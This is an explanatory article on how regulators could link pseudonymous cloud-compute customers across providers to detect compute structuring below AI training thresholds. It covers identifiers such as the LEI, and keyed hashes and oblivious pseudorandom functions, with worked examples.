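# Linking pseudonymous compute customers across cloud providers without a central identity database

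## Why regulators miss a customer who rents from several clouds

A customer who rents from three cloud companies can stay under a legal limit on computing power at each one but exceed it in total, and none of the three can tell. Pseudonymous linkage lets a regulator recognise that reports from several companies concern the same customer, without learning who the customer is. Each company reports how much computing power the customer used, with a code in place of the customer's name. When the codes match, the regulator can add up the amounts. The method is part of compute governance, the branch of AI policy that works through the supply of computing power rather than through finished models.

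No government appears to operate such a scheme for AI computing or to have formally proposed one. The techniques come from cryptography, and the most similar systems already in use are in finance and public administration.

### Renting compute and counting it

Compute is the processing power and infrastructure that developers need to train and run AI models. Few developers can afford to build their own data centers, so most rent chips from companies called compute providers. Most of these are cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A customer orders a number of chips for a period, uses them over the internet and pays by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour).

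Billing therefore gives every provider a record of which chips each customer used and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made that record the basis of a proposal for regulation. A provider, they pointed out, can turn chip-hours into a total of floating-point operations, or FLOP, without looking at the customer's code or data. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP counts an amount of work, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures a speed.) The conversion is:

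total FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so it can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. Assuming for illustration that they do useful work 40 percent of the time, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 71 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for about ten months.

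The bill shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not how fully the customer used them, so a provider can only estimate the compute used or give an upper limit. The bill also combines the training run with other work. Developers rerun and abandon experiments, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times the compute of the training run itself. Serving a finished model to users also takes chip-hours, and a provider cannot always distinguish that work from training.

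Rules still use total FLOP because it is the only quantity an outsider can estimate before a model exists, and because more computation has typically meant a more capable model. In 2023 Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models. They did not treat it as permanent. Better algorithms reach the same result with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold over time, while growing experience with the risks may be a reason to raise it. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised models relevant to chemical or biological weapons, need so little compute that no sensible threshold would cover them.

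### Structuring

Banks met the problem of the divided customer first. United States law requires a bank to report cash transactions above $10,000 in one day. Customers who wanted no report began to split their money among days and accounts, a practice that lawyers call structuring. As Egan and Heim recount, regulators left the reporting duty unenforced from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then brought a sharp rise in reports, and more evasion by customers along with it. Congress made structuring itself a crime in 1986. (Egan and Heim credit the PATRIOT Act of 2001, which amended an offence already on the books.)

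In compute structuring, a customer divides computing work among accounts or providers so that each part stays below a regulatory threshold, just as people split bank deposits to avoid reports. But bank reports carry names and go to a single agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in the US Treasury, so an official can match two reports on one person by ordinary means. A compute scheme without names needs another way to match reports. It also needs a reporting floor, an amount of compute well below the threshold at which providers must already file a report. Without such a floor in banking, a $9,000 deposit produces no currency report, and officials have nothing to match unless the bank notices something suspicious on its own.

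The example from here on is a hypothetical customer that rents from three providers within one reporting period. The regulatory threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

| Provider | FLOP used | Share of threshold | H100 chip-hours at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 × 10^25 | 40% | 29 million |
| B | 3.5 × 10^25 | 35% | 25 million |
| C | 4.5 × 10^25 | 45% | 32 million |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% | 86 million |

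Developers prefer one large cluster with fast internal connections to capacity split across clouds, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. Egan and Heim add that orders of this size run to tens of millions of dollars and usually pass through a provider's sales staff. A, B and C would therefore each know that they had a large customer, but not that it was also renting from the others. The customer may have an innocent reason for splitting its orders, such as a shortage of chips at A. The 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP may also belong to several projects rather than to one divided training run, which is harder to detect.

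### The know-your-customer proposal

Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, based their proposal on banking's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is and who owns it. A cloud provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, directors, a unique number such as a tax identifier, and the identities of its beneficial owners. These are the people who control the company or hold at least a quarter of it. The provider would keep records, compare customers with government lists, and report to the government any that fit a "high-risk" profile, for instance because they have strong links to a country of concern.

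The checks would start at the threshold. Nobody knows in advance how much compute a customer will use, so Egan and Heim want providers to track the running total and set warnings before the threshold, for example at 50 and 80 percent of it. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or far more.

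That expectation holds for customers who are not trying to hide. The customer in the example never reaches the first warning, since its largest share, at C, is 45 percent. No provider would have reason to run the full check, so none would necessarily hold the verified company number that later matching would depend on. Elsewhere in the paper, Egan and Heim suggest a remedy, which is a light identity check for all infrastructure customers and the comprehensive one for those near the frontier. Linking a customer's accounts requires the light check, and it has to apply at or below the reporting floor.

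They also anticipated this evasion. They wrote that each provider should detect a single entity posing as several customers, which providers probably already do to enforce their terms of service. They proposed that providers share information to detect a customer who spreads purchases among companies. They noted that antitrust law may restrict such sharing among competitors, and that privacy could be protected with private set intersection, a protocol that lets parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. The paper does not include a design for the sharing mechanism or specify which party would add up the totals.

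### The law in December 2026

Compute thresholds have since entered legislation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. Both laws regulate developers and rely on them to count their own compute. Neither requires cloud companies to report how much compute their customers use, so regulators have no independent count when a developer fails to report.

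In the United States, a January 2021 executive order required the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, as a measure against hacking. In January 2024 the department proposed rules to carry this out and added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty drew on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. Even if it had, each provider would have held records of only its own customers, with no way to compare them with other providers' records.

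American export controls have moved further. A rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, makes the licence conditional on the buyer using KYC procedures to screen out unauthorised parties who try to use the chips remotely. On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a broader measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, while the agency collects comments until 19 January 2027.

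The rule targets companies that cannot lawfully buy advanced chips but can rent time on them abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a chip's TPP, or total processing performance, is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations times the bit length of the numbers involved. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold.

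This is a limit on capacity rather than accumulated FLOP, and converting between the two requires knowing the length of the rental. Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits. A data center of that size, running at its full theoretical speed, would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for four hours has access to thirteen times the permitted capacity but accumulates roughly a seven-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP.

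The rule adds up capacity across sites only if they are "linked data centers". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as separate facilities that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that digital links count as well as physical ones. Sharing a customer does not make facilities linked, so if A, B and C are unrelated companies whose sites do not pool their work, the capacity that one customer rents from them is not added together. A customer who connected its rented clusters over a network might bring them within the definition, but that seems unsettled. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the points on which industry should comment, so both may change.

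The control does not cover compute from data centers inside the United States, because those chips were never exported. Its legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the Bureau's authority to remote access, has not become law.

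The rule has the opposite effect on privacy from pseudonymous linkage. A chip seller must obtain information about the data center's KYC checks, including whether restricted parties own or control any of its customers, and must be able to pass that information to the Bureau. If the data center refuses to provide it, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. The rule therefore spreads customer information to more companies up the supply chain but still misses a customer who rents from several unrelated providers.

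### The parties and their tools

A government could require every provider to report its customers' names and how much compute they rent, but this would create a single file showing which companies are training large models, on whose chips and at what pace. Rivals and foreign intelligence services would want that file, and a later government might find other uses for it. Egan and Heim warned that requirements that reduce privacy would provoke an industry backlash. They were thinking mainly of customers' code and data, but a developer may guard the size of its next training run almost as closely.

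Linkage without names involves a customer, a provider and a regulator. The customer rents compute from the provider, which has checked the customer's identity and knows how much compute it supplied, but not what the customer bought elsewhere. The regulator receives reports from all the providers and is supposed to learn the totals without the names. Instead of a name, it gets a pseudonym, a code that stands for the customer but does not by itself reveal who the customer is. The provider computes the pseudonym from an entity identifier, such as the customer's company registration number.

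The simplest way to make such a code is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to run the calculation backwards. Providers A, B and C could each hash the customer's registration number and report the same code without communicating with one another. But company registers are public, so anyone who holds the code can quickly hash every number in the register until one matches.

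A secret key blocks that method. The key is a long random number, and a keyed hash combines it with the registration number to produce the code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code for a guessed company to check the guess. If every provider has a copy of the key, one careless employee can expose all the customers. If the regulator has it, the regulator can compute the code for every company in the register and recover the names. The scheme therefore needs a fourth party, the pseudonym issuer, which is an outside organization that holds the secret key needed to compute pseudonyms and, in a sensible design, never sees the compute figures.

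The remaining tool, the digital signature, proves where a message came from. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the message. If the issuer signs a pseudonym, the regulator can confirm that neither the provider nor the customer made it up.

Suppose A, B and C each report the customer in the example under the same pseudonym. The regulator adds 4.0 × 10^25, 3.5 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, gets 1.2 × 10^26, and knows that some customer has passed the threshold, though not which company it is. If each provider had used its own code for the customer, the regulator would see three unrelated customers, each below half the threshold.

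## Choosing the question to answer and the identifier to feed in

Before anyone chooses a cryptographic method, a regulator must decide how much it should learn when reports match and which number or name each provider turns into a pseudonym. Cryptography cannot correct a mistake in either decision. If provider A enters a subsidiary's registration number and provider B enters the parent company's, even a perfect protocol will treat them as two customers.

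### Four possible answers

The regulator could learn only that some customer's total has passed the threshold. For the customer who rents from A, B and C, it would receive an alert without the total. That is enough to open an inquiry if the providers can pass a notice back to the customer behind the pseudonym. But the regulator could not distinguish 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP from 10^27, notice that a provider had miscounted, or apply a new threshold to old data. Someone would also have to add up the amounts without revealing them to the regulator, which requires either a trusted party or a protocol that computes on encrypted numbers.

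If the regulator receives the total itself, it can attach stricter duties to larger amounts and see which customers are close to the threshold. However, it then holds a figure that developers guard closely.

Linked reports for one period show the regulator the entries behind the total (4.0, 3.5 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP), each with its provider and dates. The regulator can check whether the rentals overlapped or followed one another, which helps it judge whether they served one training run or several unrelated projects. It can also ask a single provider to correct an entry. However, anyone who obtains the file also has more detail to compare with outside news about who rented what.

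In a linked history, a customer keeps the same pseudonym from one period to the next. Regulators may want this because training runs can span reporting periods. Suppose a customer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the last months of one year and the same amount in the first months of the next. If pseudonyms change every January, the regulator sees two customers below the threshold. But a permanent pseudonym links all of a customer's records, so anyone who identifies the customer once can read the whole history.

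Long, overlapping periods would solve part of this. If no training run lasts more than 18 months and a new three-year period begins every 18 months, every run will fit entirely within at least one period. Each rental then falls into two periods, so the provider has to report it under two pseudonyms. If the provider puts both in one report, the regulator can link the customer's pseudonyms from period to period and rebuild the history. Filing two separate reports avoids the direct link, but the regulator may still be able to match them if both contain the same distinctive FLOP figure.

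### An algorithm that needs linked reports

The choice among these answers depends on what the regulator will do with the data. The most detailed proposal comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper from the AAAI conference. They start from five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
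- Providers can record the hardware, running time, network traffic and similar measures of each job without looking at the customer's code or data.
- Providers can run KYC checks.
- Providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months. (A typical run takes about 100 days.)

The last assumption defines success as slowing secret training enough, rather than making it impossible. Seferis and Fist count the scheme as "effectively safe" if evasion stretches a run to three years or more, because the field will have advanced by then.

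Their method has two stages. In the first, a provider sorts each workload, meaning a job that a customer runs on rented chips, by its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. The provider classifies a workload as training if it reaches the limits on all three measures or if the customer declares it to be training, as potentially training if it reaches one or two of the limits, and as non-training if it reaches none. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms at this stage. They argue that customers gain little by disguising a training job, because they can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations, speed and bandwidth that training requires.

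The second stage takes two inputs, a customer ID and a list of that customer's workloads. For every time interval between the first start and the last finish, the algorithm adds up the suspect workloads that run one after another, those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. If a sum reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches a separate limit, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.

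The algorithm therefore takes the customer ID as an input. Somebody must already have recognised that certain jobs at A, B and C belong to the same customer, which is the problem linkage has to solve. Seferis and Fist address this problem in a remark that providers could protect privacy by "employing customer identifiers instead of legal names". They do not explain who would assign the identifiers or how competing providers would arrive at the same identifier for a customer. They consider exchanging the data technically easy and the obstacles mainly political.

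A regulator that wants to run this algorithm itself cannot do so from a total alone, because the algorithm also uses start times, end times, speeds and data flows. The regulator needs either the linked reports for a period long enough to cover a whole run, or a protocol that performs the entire calculation under encryption.

Seferis and Fist argue from their assumptions that the algorithm would catch each way of dividing a run. They report no trial on a provider's records, and they note that the public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. They make an exception for distributed training that needs almost no communication between sites. Because of that possibility, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection through whistleblowing.

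### The reporting floor

Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage limit of 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because several smaller workloads may add up to a large one. They propose the limit for classifying workloads, but the same number can serve as a reporting floor.

If every part of a run stays below the reporting floor, then *n* parts together stay below *n* times the floor. With a floor of 10^24, a customer who wants to reach 10^26 without any report needs at least 101 parts, because 100 parts that are each below the floor add up to less than 10^26.

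| Reporting floor (FLOP) | Fewest unreported parts of a 10^26 run | H100s that reach the floor in 30 days, at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 11 | about 10,000 |
| 10^24 | 101 | about 1,000 |
| 10^23 | 1,001 | about 100 |

The floor has to apply to a customer's running total at a provider. If it applied to each job separately, a customer could run 101 small jobs in one account and never trigger a report on size alone. With a running total, each unreported part needs a different provider or a different customer identity. If there were only nine providers, splitting the work into 101 parts would require at least one of them to accept twelve identities from the same customer. A low floor forces the evader to invent customers, so the identity checks have to detect these false identities.

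Ten or more providers could host a part. Seferis and Fist's estimate of fewer than ten is for companies that can train a frontier model, but a part just under 10^24 FLOP needs only about 1,000 H100s for a month, which smaller companies can supply. The reporting duty would have to cover those companies too.

A lower floor reduces privacy and adds paperwork. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for a month may be doing ordinary scientific or commercial work, and each one adds a pseudonym to the regulator's file. The right level will also change. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that reaching a given capability takes about a third as much compute each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to keep pace, a floor of 10^24 would be just below it, and a developer would barely have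 to split a training run to stay under the floor.

### Numbers that identify a company

Once a customer passes the floor, the provider needs an entity identifier from which to compute the pseudonym. A good identifier is unique, does not change, and comes from a record that every provider can check. It should also be hard for a customer to obtain several.

A company registration number meets most of these conditions within one register. But two registers can issue the same number, so the input must include a code for the register. American companies register with individual states, and a company that opens a branch abroad may receive another number there. If one provider uses the branch's number and another uses the home number, they will produce different pseudonyms for the same company.

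Tax numbers, which Egan and Heim would have providers collect only "where applicable", have a similar problem. A company may hold tax numbers in several countries, and a foreign customer may have none in the provider's country. The rules would have to state which country's number takes priority, and what to use if the customer doesn't have that number.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) avoids both difficulties. It is a 20-character code that financial regulators promoted after the 2008 crisis to identify the parties to a transaction. Each legal entity is supposed to have only one LEI, which is valid worldwide. The last two characters are check digits computed from the others, so software can detect most typing errors before it computes a pseudonym.

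The LEI's weakness is that few businesses have one. The *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system, counted a little over 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026, about 335,000 of them held by entities in the United States. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* gives an estimate that a federal ownership law would have covered 32.6 million American businesses. The two groups differ, since that law exempted many large companies and the LEI also covers funds, but the comparison suggests about one American LEI for every hundred businesses.

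Low LEI coverage matters less for compute than it would for a census, because few businesses rent 1,000 advanced chips for a month. A government could require an LEI from any customer who reaches the reporting floor. There is a precedent in India. *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) reports that India's central bank made the LEI compulsory in March 2026 for participants in the financial markets it regulates, and that the number of Indian LEIs grew by 7.1 percent in the following quarter.

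Holders are supposed to renew the record behind the code every year. According to GLEIF, only 62 percent of LEIs were in good standing at the end of June, and in China 97.8 percent had not been renewed. A lapsed LEI can still be used for linkage because the code does not change. But the company may have moved, merged or changed its name since the record was last checked, which makes it harder for a provider to confirm that the code belongs to the customer presenting it.

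### Groups and resellers

Each of these identifiers stands for one legal entity, and large businesses usually consist of many. If one subsidiary rents from provider A, a second from B and a third from C, they will have three unrelated pseudonyms even though every identifier is correct. Providers could instead use the identifier of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group. The three rentals would then match, but so would the rentals of two otherwise unrelated divisions with the same owner. If a subsidiary were sold during a run, its pseudonym would also change partway through.

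Reports could include two pseudonyms, one for the entity and one for its ultimate parent. A company without a parent would use its own identifier for both. The regulator could then see totals at both levels, but would also learn something about the group's structure.

Providers would need reliable information about parents, and the LEI system has little. GLEIF reports that 4 percent of entities name a direct parent with an LEI and another 4 percent name one without. For 3 percent the information is not public. The remaining 89 percent report that they have no direct parent. Someone may still control them, because the system defines a parent by consolidated accounts and so leaves out an individual who owns several companies. Where a parent has an LEI, the registering organisations have fully corroborated only about half of the relationships, and about 43 percent are based only on what the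 entity itself reported.

Resellers cause errors in the opposite direction. A reseller rents capacity from cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Suppose one buys 5 × 10^25 FLOP from A and 6 × 10^25 from B for twenty unrelated businesses. The regulator sees a single customer at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and raises a false alarm. Meanwhile, a customer who bought partly from the reseller and partly from C escapes notice. Egan and Heim wanted providers to investigate the details of those who sublet compute, where relevant. For linkage, the company that deals with the final user should file the report, and the original provider should mark its sale as wholesale so that the regulator does not count the same chips twice.

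### Shell companies and their owners

A shell company is a legal entity with little or no business of its own. It can have a genuine registration number, tax number and LEI, so it passes a check that only confirms that the company exists. If one person controls three shells and each rents from a different provider, pseudonyms based on company numbers will not match.

To link the shells, the providers have to look at the beneficial owners. Each report could also include a pseudonym for each owner, so that two companies with an owner in common would share a code. This would falsely link two rival developers if the same investor owned a quarter of each. It would also miss an owner with 24 percent and no other control, because the threshold is one quarter. People are also harder to identify than companies, because passports expire, names have several spellings and there is no worldwide identification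 number for individuals.

Providers also need a way to check what customers tell them about ownership. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal database of company ownership, held by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Cloud companies could not have searched it freely, since Congress limited access mainly to authorities and, with the customer's consent, banks. But a government agency could have checked the providers' reports against it.

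The United States is now dismantling most of that record. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), issued on 11 August, announced a final rule making the exemption permanent and a plan to delete the information Americans had already filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction must still report. They report only their foreign owners.

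On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rules. According to their complaint, as summarised in Land Line's *BOI reporting*, the original law covered more than 32 million companies and the new rule covers fewer than 30,000. The states also say a foreign company can escape the remaining duty by creating an American subsidiary. They have asked the court to stop the deletion, which has a deadline of February 2027 according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*.

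The exemption stays in force while the case proceeds. The Act itself survives, and on 5 October the Supreme Court declined to review an appeals court decision upholding it, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). The states could therefore restore the reporting duty if they win, but a compute scheme designed now cannot rely on that. The provider would have to collect an American customer's ownership details itself and verify them from the company's documents.

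### Why a small disagreement breaks the match

Even if the rules settle on the LEI and every provider intends to use it, the inputs must match exactly, because a keyed pseudonym function turns nearly identical inputs into unrelated codes. A missing leading zero in a registration number or an extra space makes the same company look like a different one. The rules must therefore specify the format down to the character.

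Even a small error rate adds up across providers. If each provider records the right identifier 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each provider:

- two providers: 0.95² = 0.90
- three providers: 0.95³ = 0.86
- ten providers: 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

In the example, a single mistake is enough to hide the customer, because no two providers together reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A and B account for 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, A and C for 8.5 × 10^25, and B and C for 8.0 × 10^25. The regulator would therefore miss this customer in about 14 percent of cases. To bring that down to 5 percent, each provider would have to record the right identifier 98.3 percent of the time.

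The calculation assumes independence to simplify the arithmetic. If a customer gives all three providers the same wrong number, the pseudonyms still match and linkage works. A customer who wants to avoid a match will instead give each provider a different identifier that looks valid. The 95 percent figure accounts only for honest mistakes, not for deliberate evasion.

One remedy is to compute several pseudonyms from different details and accept a match on any of them. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2018) describes a method of this kind, which uses keyed hashes of different subsets of a person's attributes. It was written for the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which wanted to link census records without keeping readable names. A compute provider could do the same with the LEI, the tax number and the registration number. If each provider records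 each number correctly 95 percent of the time and all errors are independent, two providers will agree on at least one of the three in 99.9 percent of cases. The gain would be smaller in practice, because an employee who selects the wrong subsidiary will probably enter all three of that subsidiary's numbers.

### Approximate matching

Matching names requires more tolerance than matching numbers, and providers may receive different spellings of the same owner's name. Researchers in record linkage, the field that matches entries about one person across databases, have tried to build that tolerance into the code.

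The usual method starts by breaking a name into overlapping pairs of letters. "Northfield" gives no, or, rt, th, hf, fi, ie, el and ld. The misspelling "Northfeild" also gives nine pairs, six of them the same. The Dice coefficient measures similarity as twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names. Here it is 2 × 6 / (9 + 9) = 0.67, where 1 would mean identical sets of pairs.

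To hide the letters, the provider stores the pairs in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start as 0. Several hash functions convert each pair into positions in the row, and the provider sets those bits to 1. Similar names share most of their pairs, so their rows have many 1s in the same places. The regulator can calculate a Dice coefficient from the rows without seeing the names, and treat a score above some cut-off as a match. Culnane and colleagues point out that the method tolerates errors because of the pairs of letters, not the Bloom filter.

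The filter also does little to protect the names. Under the same hash functions, a given pair of letters always sets the same bits. An attacker with a collection of encoded names can look for bit patterns that appear about as often as common letter pairs do in a public list of names, and so infer the letters. Culnane and colleagues report that several papers had shown this frequency attack to work on Bloom filters that encode names directly. A secret key for the hash functions prevents an outsider from encoding guessed names, but it does not change the frequencies. Culnane and colleagues concluded that Bloom filters are useful for comparing sets but do not preserve privacy on their own.

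A compute scheme would have fewer records than a census, so a frequency attack would have less data to use. But the list of plausible names would be much shorter, because few companies rent chips on this scale, and words such as "labs" and "intelligence" would recur in those names.

These filters can also be inaccurate. Culnane and colleagues tested published ways of building them and found that many produced very high rates of false matches, especially when combined with approximate matching. A false match here would add together the compute of two companies with similar names and could lead to inspections of both, whereas in a census it only slightly distorts a statistic. Raising the similarity threshold for a match reduces these errors, but the method then misses more of the misspellings it is supposed to catch.

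Each provider already knows its customer's name, however, so it can do the approximate comparison before any encoding. The provider looks the name up in the official register, resolves any doubtful spelling with the customer, and computes the pseudonym from the registered identifier alone. For individual owners without a reliable number, the provider can check a passport or identity card just as carefully, but two providers that see different documents will still produce pseudonyms that do not match.

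## Pseudonyms computed with a third party's secret key

Once A, B and C have recorded the same identifier for a customer, they need a function that turns it into the same code for all three. As Culnane and colleagues pointed out about census names, anyone who can check whether a code belongs to a readable name can also try a list of names until one matches. No function prevents this, so the design has to control who can make the comparison and how often.

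### Guessing a plain hash

A plain hash controls neither. An attacker can find the LEI behind a hash by hashing known LEIs until one matches. GLEIF publishes the full list of about 3.1 million active LEIs for anyone to download, and a laptop that computes a million SHA-256 hashes per second, a modest rate for one processor core, can hash them all in about three seconds. The first 18 characters of an LEI can in principle be any digits or capital letters, which allows about 10^28 combinations, but the attacker only has to try codes that have been issued.

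Culnane and colleagues demonstrated the attack in a seminar at the Australian Bureau of Statistics. They took the SHA-256 hash of a volunteer's name, tried the names in an Australian directory, and recovered the name in a few seconds. By their standard, a hash is safe from guessing only if there are at least 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38.

A slower hash would not help much. If each calculation took a second, one core would need 36 days for the LEI list, but a thousand rented cores would finish in under an hour. Websites protect stored passwords with a salt, random text added to each password before hashing. If each provider chose its own salt, the codes for one customer would no longer match, but if all the providers used the same salt, anyone who learned it could repeat the three-second search.

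### A key that every provider holds

A shared salt that the providers keep secret is in effect a key. The usual keyed hash is a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC), which stops anyone without the key from testing guesses.

Anyone who has the key can test every candidate identifier against the pseudonyms. According to Culnane and colleagues, several papers on record linkage overlooked this and treated HMACs as irreversible. An engineer at A who obtained the regulator's file could name every customer in it, including companies that had never dealt with A. The providers could switch to a new key after a leak, but that would protect only later reports.

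*PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues, 2019), a design for pseudonyms in security logs, compares random codes with codes computed from identifiers. Random codes have no key that could be stolen, and an attacker cannot guess them, because nothing connects a code to the identifier except a record of who received it. But for A and B to give one customer the same random code, both have to consult a shared table of identifiers and codes, which is the central list of identities that the compute scheme is supposed to avoid.

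### An issuer that reads the identifiers

The providers could instead leave the key with a pseudonym issuer. Provider A sends the issuer an LEI, the issuer computes the HMAC, and A puts the result in its report. No provider can test a guess without asking the issuer, which can count the requests.

But the issuer now receives the LEI of every customer above the reporting floor, the provider's name and the date. It does not see the FLOP figures, but it can list which companies rent large amounts of compute and from which providers. Only its promise to keep no records would prevent a central database. Provider A could hash the LEI before sending it, but the issuer could recover the LEI with the same three-second search.

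### Computing on a hidden identifier

An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) lets the issuer apply its key to an identifier without learning the identifier or the result, which is why it is called oblivious. It is pseudorandom because its results look random to anyone without the key. *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups* (Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9497, describes the protocol in enough detail for programmers to implement it. It comes from a research group that reviews cryptography for the internet, and it is not formally a standard. A regulator that adopted it would have to write the technical choices into its own rules, because providers that used different versions would get different pseudonyms.

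The protocol has five steps:

1. The provider hashes the identifier to a member of a group, a set of values that the parties can combine by a fixed rule.
2. The provider picks a random number, the blind, uses it to disguise that value, and sends the disguised value to the issuer.
3. The issuer applies its secret key and returns the answer.
4. The provider removes the blind.
5. The provider hashes the identifier together with the unblinded answer. The result is the pseudonym.

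A small example shows why the blind comes off cleanly. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Multiplying by 4 again and again produces eleven different numbers before the sequence repeats:

| Power of 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 23 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 1 |

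These eleven numbers are the group. Since 4^11 = 1, the powers repeat after 11, so 4^12 is the same as 4^1. Suppose the customer's identifier hashes to 4 and the issuer's key is 7.

| Step | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a blind | 3 | 5 |
| Sends | 4^3 = 18 | 4^5 = 12 |
| Receives | 18^7 = 6 | 12^7 = 16 |
| Finds the number that cancels the blind, modulo 11 | 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 = 1 | 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 = 1 |
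| Recovers | 6^4 = 8 | 16^9 = 8 |

Provider A raises 4 to the power 3, the issuer raises the result to the power 7, and A raises that to the power 4. The exponents multiply to 84, which is 7 modulo 11, so only the issuer's key remains and the result is 4^7 = 8. Provider B's calculation is different but also ends in 8, so both providers compute the same pseudonym.

The issuer has seen 18 and 12, but it cannot tell that the two requests concern the same customer or which company that customer is. A company whose identifier hashes to 2 would also have produced 18 if A had chosen 6 as its blind, because 2^6 = 18. For any company on the list, some blind gives 18, and A chose its blind at random. Davidson and colleagues therefore call the secrecy of the input unconditional, meaning that no amount of computing power would help the issuer.

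The key has weaker protection. In the example, A can read from the table that 8 is the seventh power of 4. The groups in the specification are far too large for such a table (one has about 7 × 10^75 members), and nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find the exponent. A large enough quantum computer could find it, and anyone who had kept an old file of pseudonyms could then start guessing the identities behind them.

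A variant lets both sides add an input that is not secret, such as the reporting period. The issuer derives a number from the period, adds it to its key, and uses the inverse of the sum as the exponent. If the first period gives 3, the sum is 10, whose inverse modulo 11 is also 10, and the customer's value is 4^10 = 6. If the next period gives 2, the sum is 9, its inverse is 5, and the value becomes 4^5 = 12. The customer's pseudonym changes with the period without a new key, and the issuer still does not learn the identifier.

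### Proving that the issuer used the right key

An issuer could, by mistake or on purpose, use one key for A's requests and another for B's. The customer would then get two pseudonyms, and the regulator would miss the match. In the verifiable form of the protocol, the issuer commits to its key in advance and attaches to each answer a proof that it used that key.

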